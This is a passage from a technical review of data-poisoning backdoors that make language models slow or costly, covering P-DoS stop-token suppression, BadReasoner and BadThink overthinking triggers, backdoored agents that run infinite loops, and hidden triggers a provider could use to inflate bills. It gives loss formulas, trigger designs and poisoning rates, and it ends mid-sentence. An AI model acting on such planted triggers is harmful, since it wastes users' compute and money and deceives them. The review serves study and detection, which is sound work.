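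Zhang and colleagues state in their 2026 survey that sponge poisoning has produced a backdoor that lengthens a language model's output, citing the 2025 journal version of the paper by Cinà and colleagues. The 2022 version does not support this claim. It tests only image classifiers, uses no trigger and measures the energy used by activations, not output length. Zhang and colleagues also cite the 2025 article for an attack on hardware that exploits sparsity, which matches the 2022 experiments. The statement about language models is most likely a citation error, so it is not reliable evidence for sponge poisoning in those models.

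**Early exit.** The closest counterpart to EfficFrog would be a backdoor in a language model that skips its later layers when it is already confident of the next token. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes several attacks on early-exit versions of BERT, an older model often used to classify text. One attack slowed BERT-family models by up to five times, and another study found universal triggers that slow a model without poisoning. All these attacks use crafted inputs. The survey reports no planted slowdown in an early-exit model that generates text.

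An attacker who controls the training loss could in principle adapt EfficFrog by training the intermediate layers to give uncertain predictions after a trigger. Someone who only contributes training data could not do this directly, because a training example specifies the next token but not the layer at which the model should predict it.

**Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A trigger could slow the model by making the load on the experts uneven, though it usually could not add experts, because the number per token is usually fixed. Suppose each of eight GPUs holds one expert, and the router sends each token to two experts. A thousand tokens then create 2,000 assignments, or 250 per GPU if the load is even. If every token goes to the same two experts, two GPUs have 1,000 assignments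 each while the other six wait, and that layer takes about four times as long.

Crafted prompts can cause this imbalance in a clean model. Gu and colleagues' RepetitionCurse attack used repetitive text to increase the delay of Mixtral-8x7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, by a factor of 3.06. In a busy service, tokens from other users' requests would probably even out some of the load.

Researchers have planted backdoors that work through the router to change a model's behaviour rather than its speed. *BadMoE* (2025) uses experts that a task rarely needs to make the model give a response chosen by the attacker. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) ties its triggers to particular routing paths. Both show that training can link a trigger to a choice of experts, which makes a planted slowdown more plausible, but neither demonstrates one. Gu and colleagues' index of attacks lists no training-time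 attack on expert routing that aims to cause delay.

**Speculative decoding.** This technique uses a small model, the drafter, to propose several tokens, which the main model then checks in a single parallel run. The main model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If the drafter proposes four tokens and each has an independent probability a of acceptance, one run of the main model produces an average of

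1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens.

Each run of the main model yields about 3.4 tokens when a is 0.8, but only 1.4 when a is 0.3. A trigger that lowered a by this much would more than double the number of main model runs without lengthening the reply. If the attacker had altered only the drafter, the text might not reveal the attack either, because exact speculative sampling preserves the main model's output probabilities.

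Attacks on clean models can cause such drops. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses crafted prompts, and *Speedbumps* (2026) uses crafted suffixes. Some of the attacks in *Speedbumps* made speculative decoding slower than generating one token at a time. A more lenient acceptance rule reduced the effect of one of the paper's two methods by about a fifth and of the other by more than a quarter. *Mistletoe* (2026) reduces the average number of accepted tokens while largely preserving the output that users see. We found no demonstration of a slowdown trigger for speculative decoding planted by fine-tuning, in either the drafter or the main model.

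*Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* notes that low acceptance also occurs naturally when the drafter and the main model are poorly matched. Fine-tuning only the main model could create such a mismatch, so an operator who suspects a trigger should base the clean-model comparison on the number of tokens accepted per run, and replace both the drafter and the main model.

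## Models trained not to stop

Early efficiency backdoors for language models caused unbounded drift rather than overthinking. In October 2024, Gao and colleagues introduced poisoning-based denial of service (P-DoS), a group of attacks that fine-tune a model to keep generating until it reaches the length limit. They describe P-DoS as the first denial-of-service attack on language models through data poisoning. Later attacks produce longer answers that stay fluent and faithful, such as the summaries of Li and colleagues, but the P-DoS experiments show more directly how a model learns when to stop.

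### How fine-tuning limits length

Gao and colleagues first tried to get very long output from seven models by asking for it. In 125 requests, they asked the models to repeat a phrase, extend a recursive pattern, count, write an article or reproduce source code, at lengths from 1,000 to 16,000. Every model averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. GPT-4o wrote about 1,130 tokens when asked for a 1,000-word article and about 1,210 when asked for 16,000 words.

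They suspected that the limit came from fine-tuning, since models see much longer texts in pretraining. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine ordinary examples and one with a long, repetitive reply, and varied the length of that reply. The longer it was, the more the model wrote when asked to repeat something. Its output on the other four kinds of request did not change.

Models seem to learn separate stopping points for different kinds of task, and it seems that a single example can move one of them. Gao and colleagues conclude instead that the longest response in the fine-tuning data limits output length. That seems less likely because, in their own results, the poisoned example raised the limit only for requests like itself, and GPT-3.5 counted to its 4,096-token maximum without any poisoning.

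### One long example among ten

For the first version of P-DoS, Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's fine-tuning service ten examples, the minimum it accepted. One example paired a request for repetition with a reply of 16,384 tokens, the most GPT-4o could generate. This poisoned example cost less than a dollar.

They then sent the model 100 repetition requests. After fine-tuning on ten clean examples, GPT-4o's replies averaged 488.9 tokens. With the poisoned example in the set, every reply reached the 16,384-token limit. GPT-4o mini's replies went from an average of 584.2 tokens to the same limit. On ordinary instructions from two test sets, WizardLM and MT-Bench, the poisoned models' replies were about as long as before. GPT-4 rated the quality of the replies from 1 to 10, and the poisoned models' scores stayed within 0.1 of the clean models' scores.

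This version has no hidden trigger. The model responds to an explicit request for repetition, which few honest users would send. The test requests were for between 13,386 and 16,833 repetitions, so a clean model that complied would also have written thousands of tokens. To some extent, the poisoned example taught GPT-4o to comply with a request it normally cuts short. But the poisoned models also ignored the requested number, repeating the right characters until they reached the limit.

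Other kinds of example were less reliable. With one poisoned example that counted upward, GPT-4o mini reached the limit on the same request it had seen in training, but sometimes stopped early when the number changed. Outputs for recursive patterns, articles and source code averaged only 396, 1,433 and 157 tokens respectively, even on the training request. With three or five poisoned examples out of ten, recursion and counting also worked consistently, but articles and code still failed.

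The single poisoned example is 10% of the dataset, and its long reply probably makes up most of the tokens. Gao and colleagues did not test whether one such example would have the same effect among thousands of ordinary ones.

### Adding a trigger

The next versions do have a hidden trigger, and the attacker publishes the model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and replies, with 1% of the examples poisoned. Each poisoned example had a short trigger phrase in the instruction and no end-of-sequence token after the reply. The table gives the average length of replies to WizardLM instructions with the trigger added. Replies were capped at 16,384 tokens.

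| Model | Clean model | Ordinary reply, no stop token | Repetition | Recursion | Counting | Stop token suppressed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 4,533 | 3,913 | 16,384 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 3,024 | 4,383 | 13,658 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 5,080 | 5,172 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 8,500 | 9,247 | 16,384 |

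Leaving out the end-of-sequence token had almost no effect on three of the four models, probably because deleting the token stops training the model to end there but adds no text that would train it to continue. The other 99% of the examples still train the model to stop after a complete answer, and it does so even when the trigger is present.

The omission may still have a weak effect, because training on the poisoned replies makes the model less likely to stop mid-reply without ever making it more likely to stop at the end. That would explain why a higher poisoning rate made triggered replies longer. On LLaMA-2-7B, their average length grew from 135 tokens at a rate of 1% to 2,122 at 5%.

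Regular patterns worked much better. In these versions, the poisoned reply ignores the question and repeats a letter, extends a recursive sequence or counts upward. Unlike an answer, these patterns have no natural end, and each next item is easy to predict, so a model that has learned the rule can keep applying it. On LLaMA-2, the pattern and the missing stop token each lengthened the output, and combining them lengthened it most.

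The poisoned replies in the training data could be very short. The attack reached full strength once they exceeded 5 tokens for repetition, or 20 for recursion and counting, yet the models generated thousands of tokens. This fits the earlier finding about length if the limit on output comes from where the training examples stop, because the poisoned examples never stop.

The repetition averages for the LLaMA models are close to the context lengths Meta designed them for, 4,096 tokens for LLaMA-2 and 8,192 for LLaMA-3. Many of the loops may have broken down once the text exceeded that length, although Gao and colleagues do not examine this.

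### Suppressing the end-of-sequence token

The strongest version changes the training loss. The poisoned examples have ordinary replies, again without the end-of-sequence token, and training minimises

L = λL₁ + L₂,

where L₂ is the usual fine-tuning loss, λ sets the strength of the attack, and

L₁ = (1/K)[log p(E | x) + log p(E | x, y₁) + … + log p(E | x, y₁ … y_{K−1})].

E is the end-of-sequence token and K is the number of tokens in the reply. Clean examples use only the usual loss, L₂. Gao and colleagues apply the new term at every position because they can't predict where the model would otherwise stop.

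L₁ falls whenever stopping becomes less likely. A stop probability of 0.1 contributes about −2.3 to the sum and a probability of 0.0001 about −9.2, with no lower bound. The usual loss also discourages stopping in the middle of a reply, but this effect fades as the stop probability, p, gets small. Its gradient with respect to the stop token's raw score is proportional to p, while the gradient of L₁ is proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.01 and equal weighting, the gradient of L₁ is 99 times as large.

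Two of the four models then ran to the cap on every triggered prompt, since the average can equal the maximum only if every reply reaches it. Gao and colleagues varied the method on LLaMA-2-7B to see which parts mattered:

- **Strength.** With λ at 0.001, the trigger had no real effect. At 0.01 it produced an average of 13,580 tokens, and at 0.1 every reply reached the cap.
- **Usual loss.** Without L₂ on the poisoned examples, triggered replies still reached the cap, but replies without the trigger doubled in length to 269 tokens and scored slightly worse.
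- **Stop token.** When the poisoned examples kept their end-of-sequence tokens, triggered replies still averaged 14,824 tokens.
- **Poisoning rate.** A rate of 0.1% was enough for every triggered reply to reach the cap. At that rate, repetition still produced 3,887 tokens but counting only 539. At 10%, the suppression version also lengthened replies without the trigger, from 133 tokens to 392.
- **Trigger.** Moving the trigger phrase to the start of the prompt or replacing it with a meaningless string made little difference.

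On prompts without the trigger, all the poisoned models in the main experiment scored within 0.2 points of the clean ones. The models poisoned with the suppression loss gave WizardLM replies that were 3% to 33% longer than the clean models', but on MT-Bench one model's replies became shorter. A small difference in the length of replies to prompts without the trigger is therefore poor evidence of this backdoor.

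There is little evidence on newer models. In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used P-DoS as one of three attacks to test a defence on six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They list only the standard releases and do not explain how, or whether, they poisoned the models, so their study is not a clean replication. If the attack did work on a current commercial model, it could cost more per reply. GPT-6 Astra's output limit is nearly eight times GPT-4o's, and a reply that filled it would cost $6.40.

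### Why a loop keeps going

The poisoned examples may only need to start a loop, because language models tend to continue any repetition already under way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by placing up to 100 copies of a sentence in a model's context and recording the probability of each token in the next copy. After a single copy, the probability rose for more than 90% of the tokens, and it kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the same effect when only one token repeats, which is consistent with the success of P-DoS examples that repeat a single letter.

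Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurements to eleven open models and up to 200 repetitions. Let Qⱼ be the probability that a model completes another copy after j copies. The probability that the loop lasts for at least m more copies, starting from k, is then

Q_k × Q_{k+1} × … × Q_{k+m−1}.

A loop would have about a 0.003% chance of lasting another 100 copies if every Q were 0.9, and about a 90% chance if every Q were 0.999. Q tends to rise as the copies accumulate, so a loop generally becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts.

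The software that picks the tokens can prevent a model from leaving a loop. A common setting called top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Once the loop's next token reaches the threshold by itself, the software discards every alternative, including the end-of-sequence token. With this setting, 71% to 100% of the passages Chen and Wang tested, depending on the model, had no alternative that would end the loop during the last ten repetitions.

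Turning top-p off makes it possible for a model to escape a loop, but often it still doesn't. In tests that asked for lists, tables and other structured output, Qwen3-4B looped until its 3,000-token limit in 59 of 360 responses with its recommended settings. It still did so in 53 when no tokens were discarded and the temperature was kept at the same low value.

Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on copying circuits in the trained network. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites evidence for such circuits, in which middle-layer neurons detect a repeated pattern and later-layer neurons amplify the copying. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, attention to the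 most recent tokens rises abnormally as repeated text fills the recent context, which makes the model more confident about repeating it.

The two explanations are compatible, and an experiment by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggests how they could combine in a poisoned model. They trained a small model from scratch to find paths through simple graphs. In 0.1% of the training examples, the path went back and forth between the same two points. These examples hardly changed the model's behaviour early in a response, but once it had started going back and forth, the probability of continuing climbed towards 1, whereas it stayed roughly constant in a model trained without them. The task was artificial and had no trigger, but the result shows that a tiny share of looping data can make loops much harder to escape.

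These studies are all about repeated text or actions, so they explain the repetition version of P-DoS better than the counting version, in which no number repeats.

### Agents that get stuck

Gao and colleagues also planted backdoors in agents. When the trigger was present, a coding agent wrote a program containing an infinite loop, and an agent that operated a computer issued a command that did nothing but wait. A shopping agent chose a product with a broken purchase button, which the attacker would have to place on the website beforehand. The attacks succeeded in at least 90% of triggered tests and never occurred without the trigger. On ordinary tasks, the backdoored agents performed about as well as clean ones. The coding attack used a poisoning rate of 1%, and the other two used 20%.

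The coding and computer agents waste time rather than tokens. An infinite loop takes only a few words to write, so the agent's output can be short while the program occupies the machine indefinitely. Token counts would not reveal this, but a time limit on each program or command would stop it. The success rates measure how often an agent took the planned action, not how much computing time the action wasted.

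### What a tester can look for

P-DoS is easy to see with the right trigger and a cap far above the length of a normal reply, because many replies reach the cap. Trying several prompts for each suspected trigger is worthwhile, because a single reply may stop early. Even with the suppression loss, the average reply length for LLaMA-2-13B was below the cap, so some of its replies must have stopped before reaching it.

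Repetition in the output is another sign, but a search for exact repeats would miss a model that keeps counting. Clean models can also loop, so the tester should run the clean model on the same prompts with the same settings for comparison. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, looped in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems when it always picked the most likely token.

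Many systems apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared and can also hide a loop. Chen and Wang found that with a penalty that grew each time a token was reused, every passage had an exit by the end of their test. A backdoor could therefore pass a test that uses such a penalty and then cause loops in a system without one, so it is safer to test with penalties switched off.

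A tester who has the weights can also check the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which should be high after a complete answer. In the P-DoS runs that *PD3F* reports on Llama-3.1-8B, the token's score stayed low until the 4,096-token cap.

In the training data, the GPT-4o attack leaves one extremely long reply, while the triggered versions leave replies with no end-of-sequence token. Those replies may be only a few tokens long, so a search for long examples would miss them. Training software often adds the token automatically, so it usually doesn't appear in the raw text, and the tester should inspect the token sequences that the model trains on. A token can also be missing for an innocent reason, such as software cutting off an example that is too long. If the publisher controlled the training loss, the model may still have a backdoor even when every example has its end-of-sequence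 token, because the suppression term worked almost as well when the poisoned examples kept the token.

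## Reasoning models trained to overthink

Output that repeats a letter until it hits a limit is easy to notice. Extra tokens are harder to notice in a reasoning model's trace, because long traces are normal and the user may never see them. BadReasoner, which Yi and colleagues released in July 2025, trains a model to check its work more often than it needs to. BadThink, which Liu and colleagues released in November 2025, trains a model to write a long, general passage before it starts on the problem. Both groups intend the trace to end normally and the answer to stay the same.

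### Extra checks on demand

Most backdoors are either on or off, but BadReasoner also lets the attacker control how many extra checks the model makes. The attacker does this by adding a rare keyword to the prompt S times, where S sets the number of checks. To create the poisoned examples, Yi and colleagues took questions that already had a correct reasoning trace and had a second language model extend each trace by exactly S "refinement steps", such as verifying the result again or solving the problem another way. They paired each extended trace with a question that contains the keyword S times, so the model learns to add one step for each keyword.

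One test question was how long two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if one places four pieces a minute and the other places two. A backdoored 7-billion-parameter model answered one hour with or without the trigger keyword. It used 117 tokens without the keyword. With one copy, it also verified the combined rate and used 289 tokens. With two copies, it added another check and used 368.

The training set for the main experiment had 300 examples: 100 clean, 100 with the keyword once and 100 with it twice. This 67% poisoning rate is realistic mainly for someone who publishes a whole model. Yi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for five reasoning models, and trained clean models on the 300 original examples. They tested each model on 100 questions from each of three collections: GSM8K (school-level word problems), Math-500, and CoT-Flan (mixed questions on common sense and logic). The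 table gives the backdoored models' results with zero, one and two copies of the keyword.

| Model | GSM8K, tokens | GSM8K, % correct | Math-500, tokens | Math-500, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 135 / 315 / 458 | 66 / 76 / 80 | 254 / 704 / 859 | 45 / 61 / 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 142 / 315 / 421 | 81 / 80 / 81 | 236 / 778 / 898 | 42 / 72 / 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 136 / 322 / 417 | 86 / 82 / 85 | 243 / 680 / 871 | 46 / 69 / 76 |
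| Marco-o1 | 171 / 330 / 427 | 74 / 75 / 76 | 261 / 756 / 892 | 32 / 64 / 61 |
| QwQ-32B | 162 / 313 / 424 | 87 / 87 / 88 | 269 / 759 / 891 | 49 / 78 / 78 |

On CoT-Flan, two copies of the keyword raised average output from 62–87 tokens to 272–281. Across the three collections, the inflation rate was 193–350% with one copy and 250–445% with two. The keyword changed the clean models' average output by at most 16%, so the increase came from the backdoor rather than the keyword itself.

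The second copy always added fewer tokens than the first. On Math-500, the first added 437 to 542 tokens and the second only 120 to 191. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, found a similar pattern with several other ways of lengthening output. In their tests, the first intervention sharply reduced the probability of the end-of-sequence token, and strengthening it reduced the probability only slightly more. For BadReasoner, a simpler explanation may be that the second language model wrote shorter steps when it had to fit in two.

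Yi and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned a general rule. They trained all five models on examples with one, two and three copies of the keyword, then tested them with four. Output on GSM8K was longer still with four copies. Accuracy rose slightly with the first few copies and then levelled off. Four copies is only one more than the models saw in training, so the result does not show that they would add a check for every copy at much higher counts, such as twenty.

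The backdoor also worked with fewer poisoned examples. When the 7B model was trained on 100 clean examples and only 20 poisoned examples per level, two copies of the keyword still produced longer output than one. The backdoor also worked when the trigger was a short everyday question, and when the trigger came at the start of the prompt. Neither a system prompt that asked for concise answers nor further training on clean examples removed the effect.

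### Some of the extra reasoning is useful

On Math-500, one copy of the keyword raised every model's accuracy by 16 to 32 percentage points. With 100 questions, chance can move a score near 50% by about 10 points in either direction, so it is unlikely to explain gains this large in all five models. Much of the supposedly redundant reasoning therefore helped the models answer correctly. Yi and colleagues also suggest explaining the gains this way, since models do better when they reason for longer.

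*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides independent evidence from experiments in which models attempted each problem twice, the second time with a cue to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on mathematics problems, but by less than half a percentage point on crossword clues.

On BadReasoner's other two datasets, the extra tokens mostly didn't improve accuracy. On CoT-Flan, the trigger changed each model's accuracy by at most four points, though two copies of the trigger more than tripled each model's output. On GSM8K, only the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 improved clearly. So the same backdoor can cause overthinking on easy questions and improve the answers to hard ones.

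The gains on Math-500 also reflect how little the models reasoned without the trigger. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, measured unmodified versions of two of the same models. The 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 591 tokens on GSM8K and 3,095 on Math-500, and answered more than 92% correctly on each. After Yi and colleagues' clean fine-tuning, it averaged 130 tokens on GSM8K, with 82% correct, and 242 on Math-500, with 44% correct. The original traces in their fine-tuning data were mostly under 500 tokens, so the training probably taught the model to reason briefly.

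Even with two copies of the keyword, the backdoored 14B model used 421 tokens on GSM8K and 898 on Math-500, fewer than the unmodified model. Differences in test questions and scoring between the two studies are unlikely to explain the nearly thirteenfold gap between the clean and unmodified models on Math-500. BadReasoner shows that fine-tuning can tie the length of a trace to a count in the prompt, but not that the same data would make a full-length reasoning model more expensive to run than before the attack. A buyer who compared the backdoored 14B model with the original release on Math-500 would notice the drop in accuracy without knowing the trigger.

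Extra checks would probably improve accuracy less in a model that already reasons at length. Peng and colleagues had another language model judge traces from the unmodified 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, and it classed more than 80% as overthinking. On Math-500, about 60% of traces repeatedly verified something that was already correct. Prompting four reasoning models to confirm that the question was complete and then answer briefly cut average output by 37%, while average accuracy rose slightly. Because clean models normally check their work repeatedly, finding this in a trace is weak evidence of a backdoor.

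### A long passage before the reasoning

BadThink adds its extra tokens before the model starts solving the problem. To poison a reasoning trace, the attacker puts a long passage, prepared in advance, in front of the original trace. The attacker also adds a trigger to the question, but leaves the rest of the question and the final answer unchanged. The trigger is a request to double-check the reasoning, written in vocabulary so unusual that honest users would rarely type it.

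The passage has to sound like reasoning without contributing any concrete step. Liu and colleagues search for the R that maximises

λ₁ × coherence(R) + λ₂ × fluency(R), subject to length(R) > C,

where coherence measures how well the passage matches the reasoning in the clean data, fluency measures how natural it sounds, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that add up to 1. A language model writes several candidates and scores them. The best ones and their scores then guide the next round.

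An excerpt from one such passage begins with remarks about understanding the structure of the problem and later derives a formula for the dimension of a fractal. Because the attacker writes the passage without any particular question in mind, most of it will be irrelevant to what the user asks. Zhang and colleagues class BadThink as overthinking, and its traces are meant to end normally. But a trace that spends a page on fractals before solving an arithmetic problem about shopping is mostly off task, which makes it close to unbounded drift.

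All the poisoned examples appear to share one passage, so the model probably learns to reproduce something close to it. If so, triggered traces for unrelated questions would begin with much the same text, and a tester could see this by comparing two of them. BadReasoner's added steps depend on the question, so its traces would not show this repetition. Liu and colleagues tested detection with a classifier that used features of writing style and was right about two-thirds of the time.

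### What the inflation figures measure

Liu and colleagues use four metrics:

- **Attack success rate.** The share of triggered traces that pass the threshold of twice the clean median. The formula in the appendix instead compares the two traces for each prompt.
- **Reasoning inflation ratio.** The length of the triggered trace divided by the length of the clean model's trace for the same prompt, averaged over prompts.
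- **Benign accuracy drop.** The clean model's accuracy minus the backdoored model's, both without the trigger.
- **Triggered accuracy change.** The clean model's accuracy without the trigger minus the backdoored model's accuracy with it.

The inflation ratio averages the ratios of individual traces, so short traces influence it more than they influence the inflation rate used for BadReasoner above, which divides one average length by another. Suppose a backdoor adds 9,000 tokens to each of two traces that would normally take 100 and 1,000 tokens. The individual ratios are 91 and 10, which average 50.5. Dividing the average triggered length by the average clean length gives 17.4, which is closer to the effect on the bill.

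In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 500 examples, 30% of them poisoned. They tried two passage lengths, with C set at 20,000 and 40,000, but describe the unit variously as words, tokens and characters. Characters fit best, because 40,000 characters is about 10,000 tokens, which is about the length of the triggered responses they describe in detail. The table gives results for the longer passage, with accuracy changes as printed in the paper.

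| Model | Math-500, inflation ratio | Math-500, accuracy change | GSM8K, inflation ratio | GSM8K, accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17.58 | −37.06 | 62.58 | −81.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.88 | −8.37 | 63.85 | −5.33 |
| OpenR1 7B | 10.73 | −9.09 | 51.26 | −26.67 |
| Light-R1 7B | 16.44 | −23.08 | 57.40 | −85.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 17.12 | 0.00 | 54.79 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 12.14 | −7.69 | 59.55 | 0.00 |

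The attack success rate was 100% in every row. With the shorter passage, it was 100% except for the 14B model on Math-500, where it was 94.87%. The shorter passage gave ratios of about 7 to 12 on Math-500 and 30 to 40 on GSM8K.

Liu and colleagues attribute the higher ratios on GSM8K to its questions inviting more open-ended reasoning. Arithmetic offers a simpler explanation. If the passage adds L tokens to a trace that normally takes c, the ratio is

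(L + c)/c = 1 + L/c,

so the same passage produces a higher ratio on easier questions, which need less reasoning. This also fits the results on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, where the ratio was only about 5.

The size of the ratio therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and BadThink's baselines also look short. A ratio of 63.85 from a 10,000-token passage implies normal traces of roughly 160 tokens on GSM8K, and a ratio of 14.88 implies roughly 720 on Math-500. Peng and colleagues' unmodified models, which were larger, averaged more than 550 tokens on GSM8K and more than 3,000 on Math-500. The same passage would make a 3,000-token trace a little over four times as long. The added cost is still substantial, because at $20 per million output tokens, 10,000 extra tokens add 20 cents to every triggered request, however hard the question is.

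Liu and colleagues estimate that a 32B model running on four data-centre GPUs took 5 to 10 seconds and used 0.005 kWh to produce a clean response of about 300 tokens. A triggered response of about 10,000 tokens took 3 to 5 minutes and used 0.13 kWh. The triggered response was therefore about 33 times as long and used about 26 times as much energy.

Smaller passages also worked. On GSM8K, with C set at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, triggered traces were on average about 4, 8 and 14 times as long as clean ones, and every triggered trace was more than twice as long. An attacker who wanted to avoid attention could therefore choose a smaller increase.

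Poisoning more than 10% of the examples made little difference. On Math-500, the ratio for the 7B DeepSeek model was 17.33 at a rate of 10% and between 14.88 and 17.13 at rates of 20% to 40%. For the 32B model, it rose from 10.05 at 10% to 12.14 at 30%, then fell to 10.36 at 40%. A 10% rate means 50 poisoned examples in a set of 500. The experiments included no rate below 10%, so they do not show how few poisoned examples would be enough.

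A simpler version of the attack repeats the original reasoning several times, separating the copies with a phrase such as a call to re-evaluate. Training the 7B DeepSeek model on traces with six copies gave ratios of 2.82 on Math-500 and 8.43 on GSM8K. With nine copies, the ratios were 36.89 and 141.25. Nine copies should make a trace only about nine times as long, so the model was probably stuck in a loop in many of these runs.

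### BadThink compared with OverThink

Liu and colleagues also compared BadThink with OverThink, the attack that puts a decoy problem in the model's input. They tested both on the same mathematics questions with the 14B DeepSeek model. BadThink produced traces more than twice the median clean length in 94% of runs, compared with 20% for OverThink. Nearly all the OverThink traces were under 3,000 tokens, while BadThink's often exceeded 10,000.

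BadThink was therefore more reliable in that test, but backdoors are not necessarily stronger than decoys in general. OverThink's Sudoku decoy led to far longer traces in its developers' own tests. The two attacks also need different access. *CODE* (2026), which describes another attack through retrieved documents, dismisses fine-tuning attacks as infeasible in commercial deployments because they need privileged access. That claim is too broad, because some companies fine-tune on outside data or adopt a model that someone else has trained.

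### Whether the answers survive

Liu and colleagues' results for the smaller models contradict their claim that BadThink lengthens the reasoning trace without altering the final answer. With the longer passage, accuracy changed on both datasets for all four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the change reached −85.71 for Light-R1 on GSM8K.

The negative values are most likely accuracy losses, with the formula in the appendix written the wrong way round. As written, the formula gives a negative value when the triggered model is more accurate than the clean one. But a gain of 85.71 points would require the clean model to have scored at most 14.29% on school-level problems, which is implausible for a model built for mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues also interpret the sign inconsistently. They follow the formula when they treat a positive value of 4.95 as evidence of instability,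 but they describe accuracy as getting worse in the repetition experiment, where the values become more negative.

The test sets were also tiny, with 15 questions for each model and dataset. Liu and colleagues give this number in the appendix but not in their conference version. One answer out of 15 is worth 6.67 points, so changes of 7 or 8 points could come from a single answer. The benign accuracy drop ranged from −13.33 to +13.33 points in the main results, or about two answers either way. A change of 85.71% is exactly 12 out of 14, which would fit a set of 15 with one question removed. If so, it is a large loss even for so small a sample.

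They also screened the questions and removed outliers and "degenerate traces" after the runs, so the 100% success rates cover only the runs that remained. This could hide failures, because the attack might fail by producing a trace that collapses into a loop.

The 14B and 32B models mostly kept their accuracy. Across both passage lengths and both datasets, six of their eight accuracy changes were zero, and the other two were 4.95 and −7.69. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at returning to the question after 10,000 tokens of unrelated text. But the evidence is weak, because a backdoor that spoiled one answer in ten would still have about a 20% chance of spoiling none in a set of 15.

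BadReasoner has better support for the claim that the trigger does not harm accuracy, since it used 100 questions per dataset and no model's accuracy fell by more than four points when the trigger was added. But the trigger does change answers. Where accuracy on Math-500 rose from 42% to 72%, at least 30 of the 100 answers changed from wrong to right. A tester who happened to include the trigger in an accuracy test could notice that jump.

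An overthinking backdoor may change accuracy as well as lengthen the trace, so testers shouldn't rule out a phrase as the trigger just because it also sharply raises or lowers accuracy.

### Later backdoors

Few other attacks of this kind had appeared by late 2026. *Rethinking Reasoning*, published in July, compares more than 20 attacks on reasoning, and BadReasoner is the only one whose stated goal is excessive reasoning. The survey gives its success rate as above 95%, but Yi and colleagues report no such rate and measured only length and accuracy.

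In the closest successor, Chen and colleagues studied how a dishonest provider could inflate customers' bills. One of their five attacks uses a LoRA adapter with a hidden trigger. As in BadThink, each poisoned example puts a fixed long passage before the normal response. The provider adds the trigger to selected requests, so the customer never types or sees it. The extra text appears in the visible response, so the attack also works on models without a reasoning trace.

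Each of the five attacks made average output more than 10.2 times longer on all four open models tested. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.88 percentage points across the five attacks, but four of them involve no fine-tuning.

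## Correct answers that are several times too long

An attentive reader could recognise the padding that the backdoored reasoning models produce. But in the attack that Li and colleagues released in October 2026, along with a detector and a repair method, the extra text is useful content. When asked for a one-sentence summary, the model writes a summary that is good except that it is a paragraph long.

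### Pairing brief requests with long summaries

The attacker is a data contributor who can alter only a small part of the fine-tuning data. In the clean data, each document appears in two training examples. One pairs an instruction to summarise the text "tersely" with a short reference summary, and the other pairs a request for a verbose summary with a long one. In 2% of the terse examples, the attacker adds a trigger to the instruction and replaces the short summary with the long one for the same document, leaving the verbose examples unchanged.

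Fine-tuning therefore teaches even a clean model to write both kinds of summary, so the poisoned examples only have to teach it when to write the long kind. That probably makes this backdoor easier to plant than BadThink, whose poisoned examples have to teach the model a passage it would never otherwise write. This may also explain why so few poisoned examples are enough. One of the two datasets has 1,129 usable training documents, so if the researchers trained on all of them, they poisoned only about 23 examples. They report no results for other poisoning rates or for training data without the verbose requests.

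That dataset, Multi-LexSum, contains expert-written summaries of civil rights lawsuits at three lengths. The case files are too long to use as input, so the model reads the longest summary and learns to condense it to a paragraph or a sentence. The other dataset, CNN/DailyMail, pairs news articles with short summaries. A small language model expanded these summaries to create the long ones. In the main experiments, the trigger came before the instruction and was either the word "seriously" or a three-word phrase containing it.

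### Inflation rate and stealth ratio

The main measure is the inflation rate. For a model M, a document x and a test instruction I′, it is

100% × average of |M(x, I′)| ÷ average of |M(x, I_terse)|,

where |·| is the number of tokens generated and I_terse is the plain request for a terse summary. A rate of 100% means that I′ has no effect on length. A rate of 670% means that the summaries are 6.7 times as long, which is an increase of 570%.

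Because both lengths come from the same model, a model that is wordy in general doesn't get a high rate. But the inflation rate would also fail to show whether poisoning had lengthened the model's ordinary terse summaries. Li and colleagues check for this with the stealth ratio, which compares the poisoned model Mₚ with a clean model M_c on requests without the trigger:

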